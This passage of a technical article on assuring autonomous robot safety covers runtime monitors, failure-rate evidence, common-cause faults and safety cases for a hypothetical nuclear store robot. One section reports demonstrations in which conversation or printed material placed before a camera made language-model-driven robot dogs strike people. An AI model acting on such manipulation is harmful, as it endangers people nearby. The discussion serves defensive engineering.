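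If the software draws each situation independently, it needs about 130 flights on average to cover all 32. Even those flights would miss some conditions. The mine is either lit or completely dark, so no flight takes place in dusty half-light, and the grid omits wind, although the researchers' wider description of the mine includes airflow, dust and methane. One flight per situation can also easily miss occasional failures. If a situation causes a crash one time in ten, the drone will pass a single test of it 90% of the time.

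To test whether the method detects faults, Proma and colleagues added three faults to the software: a three-second delay in noticing people, a false collision report every 20 seconds, and a looser test for whether the robot had reached a waypoint. The method logged a violation in every case. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a method that detects only 37% of faults would still detect all three about one time in twenty. The false collision reports led to a real collision with a wall, so false alarms can be dangerous.

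### Requirements that hardware could not meet

A simulated robot can also do things that the real one cannot. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot arm that grasps a discarded rocket motor by its nozzle and pulls it closer. The setting is space, but inspection robots that grip the poles of a pier have to satisfy similar requirements.

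The researchers wrote 20 requirements and generated monitors for some of them, which checked the logs of each run. In simulation, the robot met them all. On the physical test rig, the monitors reported two violations:

- The gripper had to apply 180 newtons, which was the real gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it.
- The arm had to pull the target at least 0.3 metres, but the arm's own safety mode enforced a shorter pull.

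The researchers relaxed the required force to 100 to 180 newtons and the minimum pull to 0.2 metres, guided by experiments and similar real cases. The robot then met its requirements on the rig. The paper's text gives the pull in centimetres, but its requirements table and logs give metres.

Changing a requirement because the hardware cannot meet it is reasonable only if the new one still prevents the accident. Another trial offers some evidence on whether it does. The researchers deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons, the target slipped out, and the monitors detected the violation. A grip of 40 newtons is therefore too weak, but a heavier or more slippery target might also escape a grip of 100 newtons. The log recorded the loss of the target right after the low force reading, so even a monitor running live might have left little time to react.

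The target was required to be motionless before contact. Both the simulation and the rig met this requirement by design, because nobody set the target moving, so their agreement does not show whether it would be met with a tumbling target.

### Corroboration between model, simulation and experiment

Webster, Western and co-workers based *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* on the principle that when two kinds of evidence disagree, at least one contains a mistake, and looking for it can improve both. Their robot hands a person a table leg and should let go only when the person is looking at it, has a hand in the right place and is pulling. They wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in a product and at least 60% in a research prototype.

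| Evidence | Handovers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | All modelled cases | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 100 | 80% |
| Real robot with ten volunteers | 100 | 88% |
| Simulation after tuning | 500 | 87.8% |

The model checker's result satisfied the 95% requirement, but the verification model did not include the possibility that the robot might drop the leg. The simulated robot dropped it in about 20% of attempts. A later hardware test showed that this rate was too high, as the real robot dropped the leg in three of 100 attempts. In the trials with volunteers, the most common fault was the robot's failure to detect a gentle pull, which occurred in about 7% of handovers.

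Adding the measured sensor error rates to the verification model hardly changed its result. The measured rates were for whole handovers, but the model applied them to each sensor reading, so a sensor that missed a pull could still detect it on a later reading. The researchers report that, after further changes to the model, its result agreed closely with the other two results.

The match between 88% and 87.8% is weaker evidence than it appears. With 100 trials, the real success rate could plausibly lie between about 80% and 94%. The researchers also adjusted the simulator, partly by trial and error, until its individual faults occurred about as often as in the trials, which partly explains the agreement. A stronger test would be to predict the success rate for a new object or new volunteers before running the trial.

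One of the 500 simulated runs revealed a new fault, in which the control program crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time. If this happens on average once in 500 handovers on the real robot, there is an 82% chance that 100 trials would not show it. The same fault in the store robot could leave it stationary beside a container until someone fetches it.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

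Once robots are in service, their working hours also count as evidence. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, independently of each other. The chance of no failure in t hours is then e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit L, an operator needs a record so long that a robot at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−L × t) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20) / L, or about 3 / L

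For a limit of one failure per million hours, this means about 3 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year collects 400,000 hours annually and needs 7.5 years. The table gives the time for the upper limit of each safety integrity level:

| Integrity level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 9 months |
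| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 75 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 750 years |

A single failure raises the requirement at level 2 to about 4.7 million hours, or nearly 12 years. A fleet whose true failure rate is well below the limit can easily have one failure. If the rate is half the limit, the fleet has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

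The same reasoning applies to patrols. Showing that the store robot meets its limit of one contact in 10,000 patrols would take about 30,000 patrols without contact, or 82 years at one a day. A Bayesian estimator can reduce the number of patrols needed if the operator can justify the prior.

The count also depends on which hours are included. An hour on the charger or in an empty corridor puts no container at risk. If the fleet spends 1% of its time near the assets, only 30,000 of 3 million hours test the relevant risk, which supports a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours near an asset. The claim of one failure per million hours holds only while the robots keep spending the same share of their time near the assets.

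### What an update or a new site does to the count

After a software update, the fleet's record describes software that the robots no longer run. Suppose the operator updates the robots every three months and the fleet collects 100,000 hours between updates. Those hours support a limit of only three failures per 100,000 hours, which is 30 times too weak for a claim of one failure per million hours. If the operator follows the strictest rule and restarts the count after each update, the record will never support a stronger claim at this rate of use.

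Engineers who want to count operating hours from before a change as evidence for the new version must justify doing so for that change. A new colour scheme for the operator's screen probably does not affect the robot's movement, but a retrained vision network can behave differently on any image, including ones that the old network handled correctly for years. A new planner can also put an unchanged safety model into situations that its operating record does not cover. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* allows engineers to keep old evidence if they can justify assuming that the change was an improvement, but this is hard to justify for a retrained network.

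Moving to a new site keeps the software and changes the mix of conditions. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* mentions the difference between inshore and offshore work as something that the safety argument for an underwater robot has to address. The weighting used by Dong and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a robot fails once in 10 million hours in clean air and once in 100,000 hours in dust:

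- At a site with dust 1% of the time, it fails about 0.2 times per million hours.
- At a site with dust 30% of the time, it fails about 3 times per million hours.

The robot meets a limit of one per million at the first site and breaks it at the second.

In practice, the operator does not know the separate failure rates for dusty and dust-free conditions. Three million hours without a failure at the first site include only 30,000 in dust, which can only rule out rates above one failure per 10,000 dusty hours. For the new, dustier site, this record therefore supports an upper limit of only about 30 failures per million hours. Some supervised hours in the new site's dusty aisles would add much more evidence than another year at the first site.

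### Records from the field

A useful service record would list hours and accidents, separate hours near the asset from the rest, give the software version and the conditions, and include every human intervention and every stop by the safety model. Stops are useful because they happen often enough for their rate to be estimated. If the store robot's safety model stops it 36 times in a year, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the true average is between 25 and 50 stops a year. A year of patrols without contact shows, with the same confidence, only that the contact rate is below about one in 120 patrols.

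Research projects seldom report counts of service hours, interventions and failures. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues compares the evidence behind 11 case studies, including the nuclear inspection robot, the mine drone and the pipe-following underwater vehicle. It lists proofs, simulations, physical tests and monitoring results, but gives none of these counts for any of the 11. Field tests of single functions fill part of this gap. For example, Malleo and Ebeido measured how far away their drone could detect real power lines, although this distance does not give a failure rate.

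In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, held between 2019 and 2021, teams ran complete robots at unfamiliar sites under fixed rules. *CERBERUS* covers one team's first two rounds, in an underground mine and in a nuclear facility that never went into service. Each round had two courses with two scored 60-minute runs on each, and only one person could supervise the robots. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, describe the final, which the same team won with legged and flying robots. By then, the competition had involved more than 300 people in 20 teams.

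These runs tested autonomy in dust, fog, darkness and mud, but they provide little evidence about rare accidents. The team's scored runs in the first two rounds totalled eight hours. If a robot had worked for all eight hours without a failure, that would support an upper limit on its failure rate of about one failure every 2.7 hours. The scores did not measure accident risk either, since teams earned a point for each object they identified and located to within 5 metres. Some of the team's drones could survive bumping into walls, a design that suits cave exploration but not the inspection of waste containers.

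The bug that kept ordering one of the team's robots home started to disrupt the mission after about 38 minutes, so half-hour trials would have missed it. It also would not have shown up in a log of collisions alone, since the main symptom was that the supervisor had to steer more and more often.

When a supervisor intervenes, nobody knows what the robot would have done next, so the intervention is hard to classify as a success or a failure. The cautious rule is to count it as a failure unless engineers can recreate the situation in a credible simulation and show that the robot recovers without help. If the operator leaves interventions out, the record describes the combined performance of the robot and its supervisor, and it no longer applies when one supervisor has to watch ten robots instead of one.

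### Checking a proof's assumptions during a mission

Some of a proof's assumptions are easy to monitor, such as those about the driver's pedals in Dennis's cruise-control example. Others, such as those about the floor's grip or the strength of the current, cannot be observed directly, so the robot can only estimate how likely they are to hold.

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, combine such estimates in three steps:

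1. Verify the robot under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula for the combinations that guarantee safety. To find these, an engineer can divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes, run the verifier on each box and keep those that pass.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates, from the observations so far, the probability that it holds.
3. Combine the estimates according to the formula. If safety requires all the assumptions, one option is to multiply the probabilities.

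The store robot's braking calculation assumes a dry floor, a scanner error of at most 5 centimetres and a delay of at most 0.2 seconds. If the monitors report probabilities of 95%, 98% and 99% that these assumptions hold, multiplying them gives a 92% probability that all three hold. This treats the assumptions as independent, but dust might affect both the floor and the scanner. The error is small at these high values, because the true probability must lie between 92% and 95% if each monitor is right. If all three monitors report 70%, the product is 34%, but the true probability could be anything from 10% to 70%.

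The individual monitors also have to be calibrated, so that an assumption holds in 90% of the cases where its monitor reports 90%. Ruchkin and colleagues measure the average and largest calibration errors, and use a separate measure that counts only overconfidence. If a monitor reports 95% when the assumption holds 80% of the time, the robot may carry on into danger, while underconfidence only causes needless alarms.

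A method for combining monitors that check assumptions was tested on two systems controlled by neural networks: an underwater vehicle and the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. When examples linking the monitors' outputs to the true state of the assumptions were available, combination rules learned from data did better still.

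A broken assumption does not always lead to an accident, so the combined figure is limited as a predictor of safety. If a robot were verified only for perfectly accurate sensors, its real sensors would break that assumption all the time, mostly without harm, and its monitor would raise alarms constantly. The theory by Ruchkin and colleagues therefore requires that the verification model account for most of the robot's safe behaviour, and that a violated assumption usually lead to failure. Engineers can widen the assumptions to meet these conditions, but that makes the proof harder.

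The monitor's confidence also takes time to change. If the store robot needs five seconds of braking data to detect a wet floor, it may reach the container first. It could instead test its brakes in the open aisle and approach slowly until the monitor's confidence is high enough. The combined figure is well suited to decisions like this, but it cannot show that the robot meets its limit of one contact in 10,000 patrols, because a calibration error of one percentage point is 100 times that limit.

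## How both models can fail at once

A simple multiplication seems to show that a good safety model can make an unreliable task model acceptable. Suppose the task model issues one unsafe command per 100 hours, and the safety model misses one unsafe command in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, like the others for the store robot. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

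or one accident per 100,000 hours. An engineer can check each factor with a few thousand tests, whereas demonstrating the combined rate directly would take about 300,000 hours without an accident.

Now suppose that 2% of the unsafe commands come from a fault that also prevents the safety model from detecting them. Each of these commands leads to an accident, so they cause one accident per 5,000 hours. The other 98% still cause only about one per 100,000 hours. Together they cause one accident per 4,800 hours, a rate about 21 times higher than the original estimate.

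Improving the safety model by a whole integrity level, so that it missed only one unsafe command in 10,000, would reduce the total accident rate by only about 4%. For shared faults to add no more accidents than independent ones, they would have to cause at most one unsafe command in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 unsafe commands, none of them caused by a shared fault. The task model would take 300,000 hours to produce that many, so multiplying the two models' failure rates saves no testing time unless engineers can stage the commands realistically.

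### What the two models share

A common-cause fault disables several parts at once. The Safe-ROS prototype is exposed to such faults because both models share one scanner and one computer. Benjumea and colleagues write that a final version should ideally have separate processors and redundant sensors. Their agent runs in Java, outside ROS, while the control software uses Python and C++. This may prevent one programming fault from affecting both, but a dirty scanner still gives both models the same bad readings.

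The interceptor forwards the planner's commands unless the agent sends a stop request. If the shared computer becomes overloaded and delays the agent, or the connection between the agent and the interceptor drops, the planner keeps control of the motors. The proof about the interceptor still holds, because no stop request has arrived. In a safer design, the agent sends "clear" several times a second, and the interceptor stops the robot when these messages cease.

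Other common causes are harder to spot on a wiring diagram:

- **A map.** The pylon-inspection drone derives its forbidden zones from recorded tower coordinates. If its planner uses the same coordinates, one wrong entry shifts both the route and the zone.
- **A training set.** Two networks with different designs may both miss a dusty container if neither saw dust during training.
- **A design assumption.** If the planner's speed and the safety model's stopping distance both assume a dry floor, a wet floor undermines both.

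Two models can also fail together without sharing anything, because some situations are difficult for any design. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments in which separately developed programs did not fail independently. Suppose two detectors each fail on 10% of the hardest 1% of demands and never on the rest, so each has a failure probability of one in 1,000. Even if their failures are independent within the hard cases, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, or one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure probabilities would wrongly give one in a million.

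### When a better planner makes the vehicle less safe

As with the store robot's learned alarm, the share of hazards that a safety model misses depends on the task model. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, therefore call the multiplication illusory when the task model keeps learning. They tested a simulated car at five stages of its training, with 2,400 scenarios per stage. A fixed, rule-based monitor detected obstacles with a laser scanner and braked, while the learned controller used other sensors.

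These are the results in heavy traffic for two of the stages:

| | Second stage | Fifth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training made the controller safer by itself but made the whole car less safe. The controller had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who reused the monitor's second-stage success rate would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic levels at the fifth stage, but the actual average was 0.174.

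The simulated car drove far worse than any commercial product, and in this setup the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect exists and do not estimate how common it is. The result shows that separate sensors are not enough to make the two models' failures independent. Engineers have to measure the models together each time they retrain a planner.

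### A safety model that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is valid even though some demands are harder than others. They started from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hardwired and simple enough that it might have no design faults.

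Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The argument uses the probability pA that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and the probability pB that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. It has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, it handles every demand, so the system can fail only if B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
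3. The system then fails only when A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design, so a failure of A on a hard demand does not make it more likely.

The chance that both channels fail is therefore at most pA × pB. For this bound to hold, either channel must be able to reach a safe state by itself, with very little machinery connecting the two. "Perfect" must mean that the design of the whole of channel B, including its sensors, never violates the critical safety property. Littlewood and Rushby leave out failures caused by worn or broken hardware, so an engineer has to account for these separately.

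The formula also treats pA and pB as known numbers. In practice, assessors have only beliefs about them, and these can be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessors may suspect that nobody understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B too. Littlewood and Rushby absorb such doubts in a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that the system then always fails:

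P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB

In the example, C is 10⁻⁵, pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻², which gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. C matches the lowest probability of common-cause failure that assessors of British civil nuclear systems are advised to claim. Improving both pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵.

The store robot's safety model monitors a task model that works continuously, so the version for monitored systems fits better. The robot's accident rate is at most M + F × pB, where M is the rate of accidents from shared parts and F is the rate of the task model's other unsafe commands. If M is one per 5,000 hours, F is just under one per 100 hours and pB is one in 1,000, this upper bound is again about one accident per 4,800 hours.

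But the one in 1,000 is now the probability that the stop function has any relevant design fault, rather than the share of commands it misses. Shared faults aside, a robot whose stop function has no such fault never has an accident, while in the assumed worst case a robot whose stop function has one has an accident about every 100 hours. Robots of the same design either all have the fault or all lack it. The calculated average therefore expresses the assessor's uncertainty, and no fleet's accident record should be expected to match it.

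The result does not help when a learned safety model is known to miss some hazards, because its probability of imperfection, pB, is then 1 and the bound is no better than the task model's own failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a small, thoroughly analyzed program. Safe-ROS's proofs cover its agent and interceptor but not its scanner code or brakes, so they would not justify such a value for the whole stop function. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a simple guard around a learned component often needs learned perception itself.

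Later work relaxes two of the premises. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, allow the assessor's beliefs about the channels to depend on each other. They multiply the claims and add the doubts, so an assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This confidence bound does not give the average failure probability.

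Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, replace "perfect" with "quasi-perfect", which means that B's failure probability is either zero or extremely small. If that small probability is at most 10⁻⁷, it adds at most 10⁻⁷ to the probability that both models fail, even if A fails on every demand where B does. A claim that B is quasi-perfect is easier to defend than a claim that it can never fail.

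### Needless interventions

A safety model can also act when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat this separately because a needless stop can happen at any time, however rarely the task model makes a mistake. The rate of needless stops is at most the rate from shared parts plus r × p, where p is the probability that the safety model has a fault that can trigger needless stops, and r is the rate at which it would trigger them if it had such a fault. They then multiply the rates of accidents and needless stops by their costs and add the results.

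Two aircraft incidents in their paper show what can go wrong:

- In 1997, an Airbus A300 was stalling repeatedly when a monitor judged that its roll data was too extreme to be real. The data was correct. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main instruments during the recovery.
- In 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines although there was fuel in other tanks. The computer in charge of the pumps could not deliver its commands. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed.

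Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the A340's designers muted the separate device to avoid false alarms, which made the backup depend on the system it was supposed to check. In the A300, the monitor followed its specification, but the specification was a poor test for the fault. A proof that the monitor was perfect would therefore not have prevented the incident.

Learned perception makes this trade-off worse. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors for a system that lands aircraft using camera images. One combination of monitors checked whether conditions were within the intended range and whether an image looked unlike the training data. It reduced the remaining hazard score from 0.202 to 0.127 but raised the score for lost availability from zero to 0.275. The image monitor rejected many foggy or noisy images that the landing network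 would have handled correctly.

### Attackers as a common cause

A random fault rarely affects both models at the worst moment, but an attacker can choose that moment and look for the part that both models depend on. We therefore can't use the accident rate from normal operation to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

Security researchers have found serious weaknesses in commercial four-legged robots, a type operators use for industrial inspection. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists one critical and two high-severity flaws in a robot built for harsh environments. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-41110* (2025), an attacker could use one of these flaws to take full control of the robot and possibly damage it or its surroundings.

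In July 2026, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, in a later version of the control app. An outsider with access to the robot's internal network could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and operate its emergency stop. Another flaw could let an attacker lock out the legitimate operator. INCIBE reported no known exploitation and no available fix.

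The problem extends beyond one manufacturer. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a new public database of security flaws with 255 entries specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 65.5% of these flaws over a network without logging in, and only 49.8% had a confirmed fix. These are percentages of known flaws, so they don't show what proportion of robots is vulnerable.

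Attackers can also exploit planners that use language models. Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in which conversation alone made a Unitree robot dog attack a person. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) reports that a security company changed a robot dog's friendly gesture into a punch by placing printed material in front of its camera. The company sells robot security and had trained the robot's model itself, so the demonstration shows only that such an attack is possible. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), which examines Unitree's four-legged robots, warns against focusing on the language model alone, because several layers of the system have weaknesses.

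Whether a verified property still protects the robot depends on what the attacker has changed:

| Attack | What still holds | What the proof no longer ensures |
|---|---|---|
| Misused language-model planner | The stop rule, if the planner cannot alter its inputs or settings | Nothing within the rule itself, but unsafe commands may become far more frequent |
| False sensor signals | A short distance reading leads to a stop request | A nearby container produces a short reading |
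| Manipulated images | Robustness proofs, for changes within the proved range | Correct output after larger changes, such as a poster in view |
| Tampered software | Proofs about the original program | The robot's actual behaviour |
| Hijacked operator link | Limits that the robot enforces after receiving a command | That commands come from the operator |

A fixed stop rule is most useful against a misused planner, because it applies regardless of why a command is unsafe. How well it protects the robot depends on why the stop function might fail. If the function misses one demand in 1,000 at random and an attacker issues an unsafe command every minute, the first miss will come after about 17 hours on average. If the function works perfectly and the attacker cannot alter it, its sensor or the brakes, repeating commands doesn't help. Either way, the attacker can still do damage that the rule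 does not cover, for instance by parking the robot in strong radiation.

Defences against false perception lag behind other defences. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) reviews 130 publications and finds that protections for communication links are already in field use, while those for perception are largely experimental. Only 15 of the publications offer peer-reviewed evidence from four-legged robots, and much of the advice comes from work on cars, drones and factory robots.

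### Separate sensors, different designs and hardware interlocks

Giving the safety model its own sensor removes the most obvious common cause of failure. The sensor should also work on a different physical principle, because two identical laser scanners fail in the same dust. If a separate radar cut the share of unsafe commands with a common cause from 2% to 0.2%, the store robot's accident rate would fall from one per 4,800 hours to about one per 33,000 hours.

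The radar also adds weight, power use, calibration work and false alarms. If an accident costs £1 million, for example, the lower accident rate saves about £180 per operating hour. Suppose the radar causes one extra needless stop every 200 hours. If a technician can restart the robot for £2,000, those stops cost £10 per hour. If each retrieval means sending people into a radioactive room at a cost of £50,000, the stops cost £250 per hour, which is more than the radar saves. The operator might instead require two out of three sensors to agree before the robot stops, but the program that compares their readings becomes a new shared part.

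Different designs help most when they perform different functions. Two teams that write the same obstacle detector from the same specification will both reproduce any mistake in that specification. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check properties taken directly from the safety case, such as the distance to a container, instead of repeating the requirements of the component it monitors. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also recommends diverse designs, but advises weighing their benefits against the added complexity and new openings for attackers. A second design needs its own verification, updates and security fixes.

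A hardware interlock cuts the motor power without using the robot's main computer. For the store robot, this could be a safety scanner wired to a relay that opens when an object is too close or the scanner loses power. Tampered planning software could not close the relay again. A fixed speed limit in the motor drive would also keep the braking calculation valid if the planner were faulty or hijacked.

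But a "hardware" interlock is open to the same attacks as software if its settings can be changed over a network. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) records a flaw that let an intruder disable safety features in a separate safety controller. Requiring physical access closes that route, but then someone has to visit the robot whenever the safe distance changes. A simple interlock is also crude, since a fixed trip distance of 50 centimetres would again keep the camera too far from the labels.

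Cutting the power is a poor fallback for robots that must keep moving to stay upright or airborne. Sabouri notes that even a 50-millisecond communication delay can make a four-legged robot miss a step and fall on stairs. A drone that loses power falls onto whatever it is inspecting. An interlock can limit these robots' speed or tilt, but to reach a safe state they need a separate landing or balancing controller with its own sensors and power supply.

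## Combining the evidence in a safety case

The operator of the nuclear store now has proofs, test results, error bounds and a log of supervised patrols. Each covers a narrow question, but the operator has to decide whether to let the robot in among the containers. A safety case connects the evidence to that decision. It starts with a top-level claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place, and breaks this down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

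Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. Yan and colleagues describe a common format, Goal Structuring Notation, in which claims are goals, strategies explain how a goal divides into smaller goals, and solutions hold the evidence. Engineers can also attach context, justifications and assumptions. One example divides the goal "the control system is acceptably safe" into two smaller goals: that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, and that they have developed the software to the right integrity level. The example also assumes that they have identified all the hazards. Because engineers can state an assumption without evidence, a reviewer would benefit from reading the assumptions first.

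British nuclear safety cases traditionally use a similar scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes mock cases with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will meet them in the future. The last claim is the hardest to support because all the proofs and trials predate the period it covers.

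### A short case for the store robot

Suppose the operator claims that the robot will touch a container on at most one patrol in 10,000 over the next year, in this store and with this version of the software. The results below are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The case covers every way the robot could touch a container | Hazard analysis and independent review | A rack might sag into the aisle, which nobody considered |
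| The planner steers too near on at most 8.5% of patrols | Trial record: 10 near approaches in 200 supervised patrols | Next year's obstacles may be different |
| A reading below 50 cm always leads to a stop command | Proof about the stop program | The proof sets no deadline, so an overloaded computer could send the command late |
| The scanner's error exceeds 5 cm on at most one approach in 2,000 | Conformal bound from 1,999 staged approaches | Dust may have built up since |
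| After a timely command, the brakes fail to prevent contact at most once in 2,000 stops | Braking calculation and 6,000 test stops without contact | All the tests used a dry floor |
| Together, these figures keep contact below one patrol in 10,000 | Probability calculated from a Markov chain | One fault could defeat both models |
| The claims stay true all year | Monitors, maintenance and control of software changes | Slow changes may go unnoticed |

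The calculation cautiously treats every scanner error above 5 centimetres as a contact. The risk per patrol is then 0.085 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or 8.5 contacts per 100,000 patrols. The operator's limit is 10 per 100,000, which leaves only 1.5 for shared faults and anything the hazard analysis missed.

The proof rules out one possible cause of contact, a missing stop command, as long as its assumptions hold. It adds no number to this sum. The rates come from the trial record, the test stops and the conformal bound, and the Markov chain combines them.

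### Why the confidence figures do not multiply

Three of the claims come with percentages, but these measure different things, so it would be wrong to report their product, about 90%, as the confidence in the case. The 95% for the planner's record and the 95% for the test stops are levels of confidence in a limit. The 99.95% for the conformal bound is a share of approaches, averaged over possible calibration sets. For any one set, the confidence that the scanner breaks the bound on at most one approach in 2,000 is only about 63%.

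The engineers can find the minimum confidence that all three limits are true by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. The doubts are 5%, 5% and 37%, so the confidence is at least 53%. With about 6,000 staged approaches instead of 1,999, the doubt about the scanner would fall to 5% and the minimum confidence would rise to 85%. Adding doubts works even if the errors are linked, whereas multiplying confidence levels requires the errors to be independent.

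All three figures also assume that the tests resemble next year's conditions. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the store will differ in a way that matters. If they enter this as its own claim, the total falls from 85% to 75%. They may count it three times or forget it if they leave it inside the other claims.

High confidence in a limit does not guarantee a low average risk either. A 1% chance that the true contact rate is one in 100 alone adds one in 10,000 to the average, which is the operator's whole allowance.

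Adding claims to a safety case can lower the overall confidence in it. If ten claims each carry 5% doubt, the confidence that all of them hold is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, reports a similar argument by the philosopher Catherine Elgin, that piling up claims undermines confidence in the overall judgement and that fewer facts with a good explanation serve better. In the store robot's case, the engineers could test the whole stop function at once. Some 3,000 realistic stops without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. This would replace two claims that need about 12,000 tests between them. However, a change to either the scanner or the brakes would then invalidate the entire result.

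### How far to trust the learned parts

The case above puts little trust in the camera network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, defend this approach, which they call "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They argue that testing is not enough, because engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has its critical properties. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend treating the network as an untrusted black box and having something outside it check its outputs while it runs.

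But a checker often needs learned perception too, for example to tell leaking waste from water, and then the argument against trusting networks also applies to the checker. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that many systems need some assurance of their learned parts. They suggest limiting the trust placed in the checker's network, for example by making it different from the main one and restricting it to a narrow range of conditions. In their 2025 paper, they add that AI-based checkers should be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. This requirement is sensible, but a safety case still needs evidence that the checker meets it.

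Other researchers try to verify the learned parts directly. Their strongest argument is that a proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that no trial would produce. But for neural networks that process camera images, the properties that can be proved are rarely the ones a safety case needs, because nobody has a formula for all the images that show a container. Research that ONR commissioned and published in April 2026 found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences.

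Advocates of verification can reply that this objection is much weaker for small networks that judge safety from distance and speed. The required property for these networks is an exact formula, and the best tools already handle such networks well. The reply does not apply to the cameras and sonar that supply the networks' inputs.

The remaining option is to accept a measured error rate, monitor the robot and extend its permitted use in stages. Engineers already accept brakes and relays that occasionally fail, and they could accept a network on the same basis if they measured its error rate under the conditions of use. The store robot might first patrol an empty aisle, then work near containers with a supervisor, and finally work alone. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR by the British safety consultancy Adelard, recommends developing assurance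 methods in a similar order, starting with systems that have at most limited control and tackling full autonomy later.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States object in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Adelard also points out that it may be very difficult to estimate how often a network will fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that retraining can change that rate.

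Taken literally, the regulators' statement is too strong, because Dong and co-workers had already published an estimate of this kind for an underwater vehicle's image classifier in 2021. But their estimate depends on seven assumptions that could each fail under water, so the regulators have good reason not to let a safety case rest on such a number alone. Staged use limits the harm from a wrong estimate, because the first errors happen where they do little damage. However, a few hundred patrols in an empty aisle provide almost no evidence about an event that happens once in 10,000.

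Monitoring has a similar gap. Adelard distinguishes failures that a monitor or a person would soon notice from outputs that are plausible but wrong. If the store robot's network labels a corroded container as sound, no alarm goes off and the robot drives on normally. The operator could have inspectors re-examine a random sample of the containers that the network passed, to at least estimate how often this happens.

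The operator can use different approaches for different parts of the robot. A fixed stop rule can guard against collisions, while measured error rates with sample checks suit the corrosion labels, where no simple rule exists and a person has time to correct a mistake.

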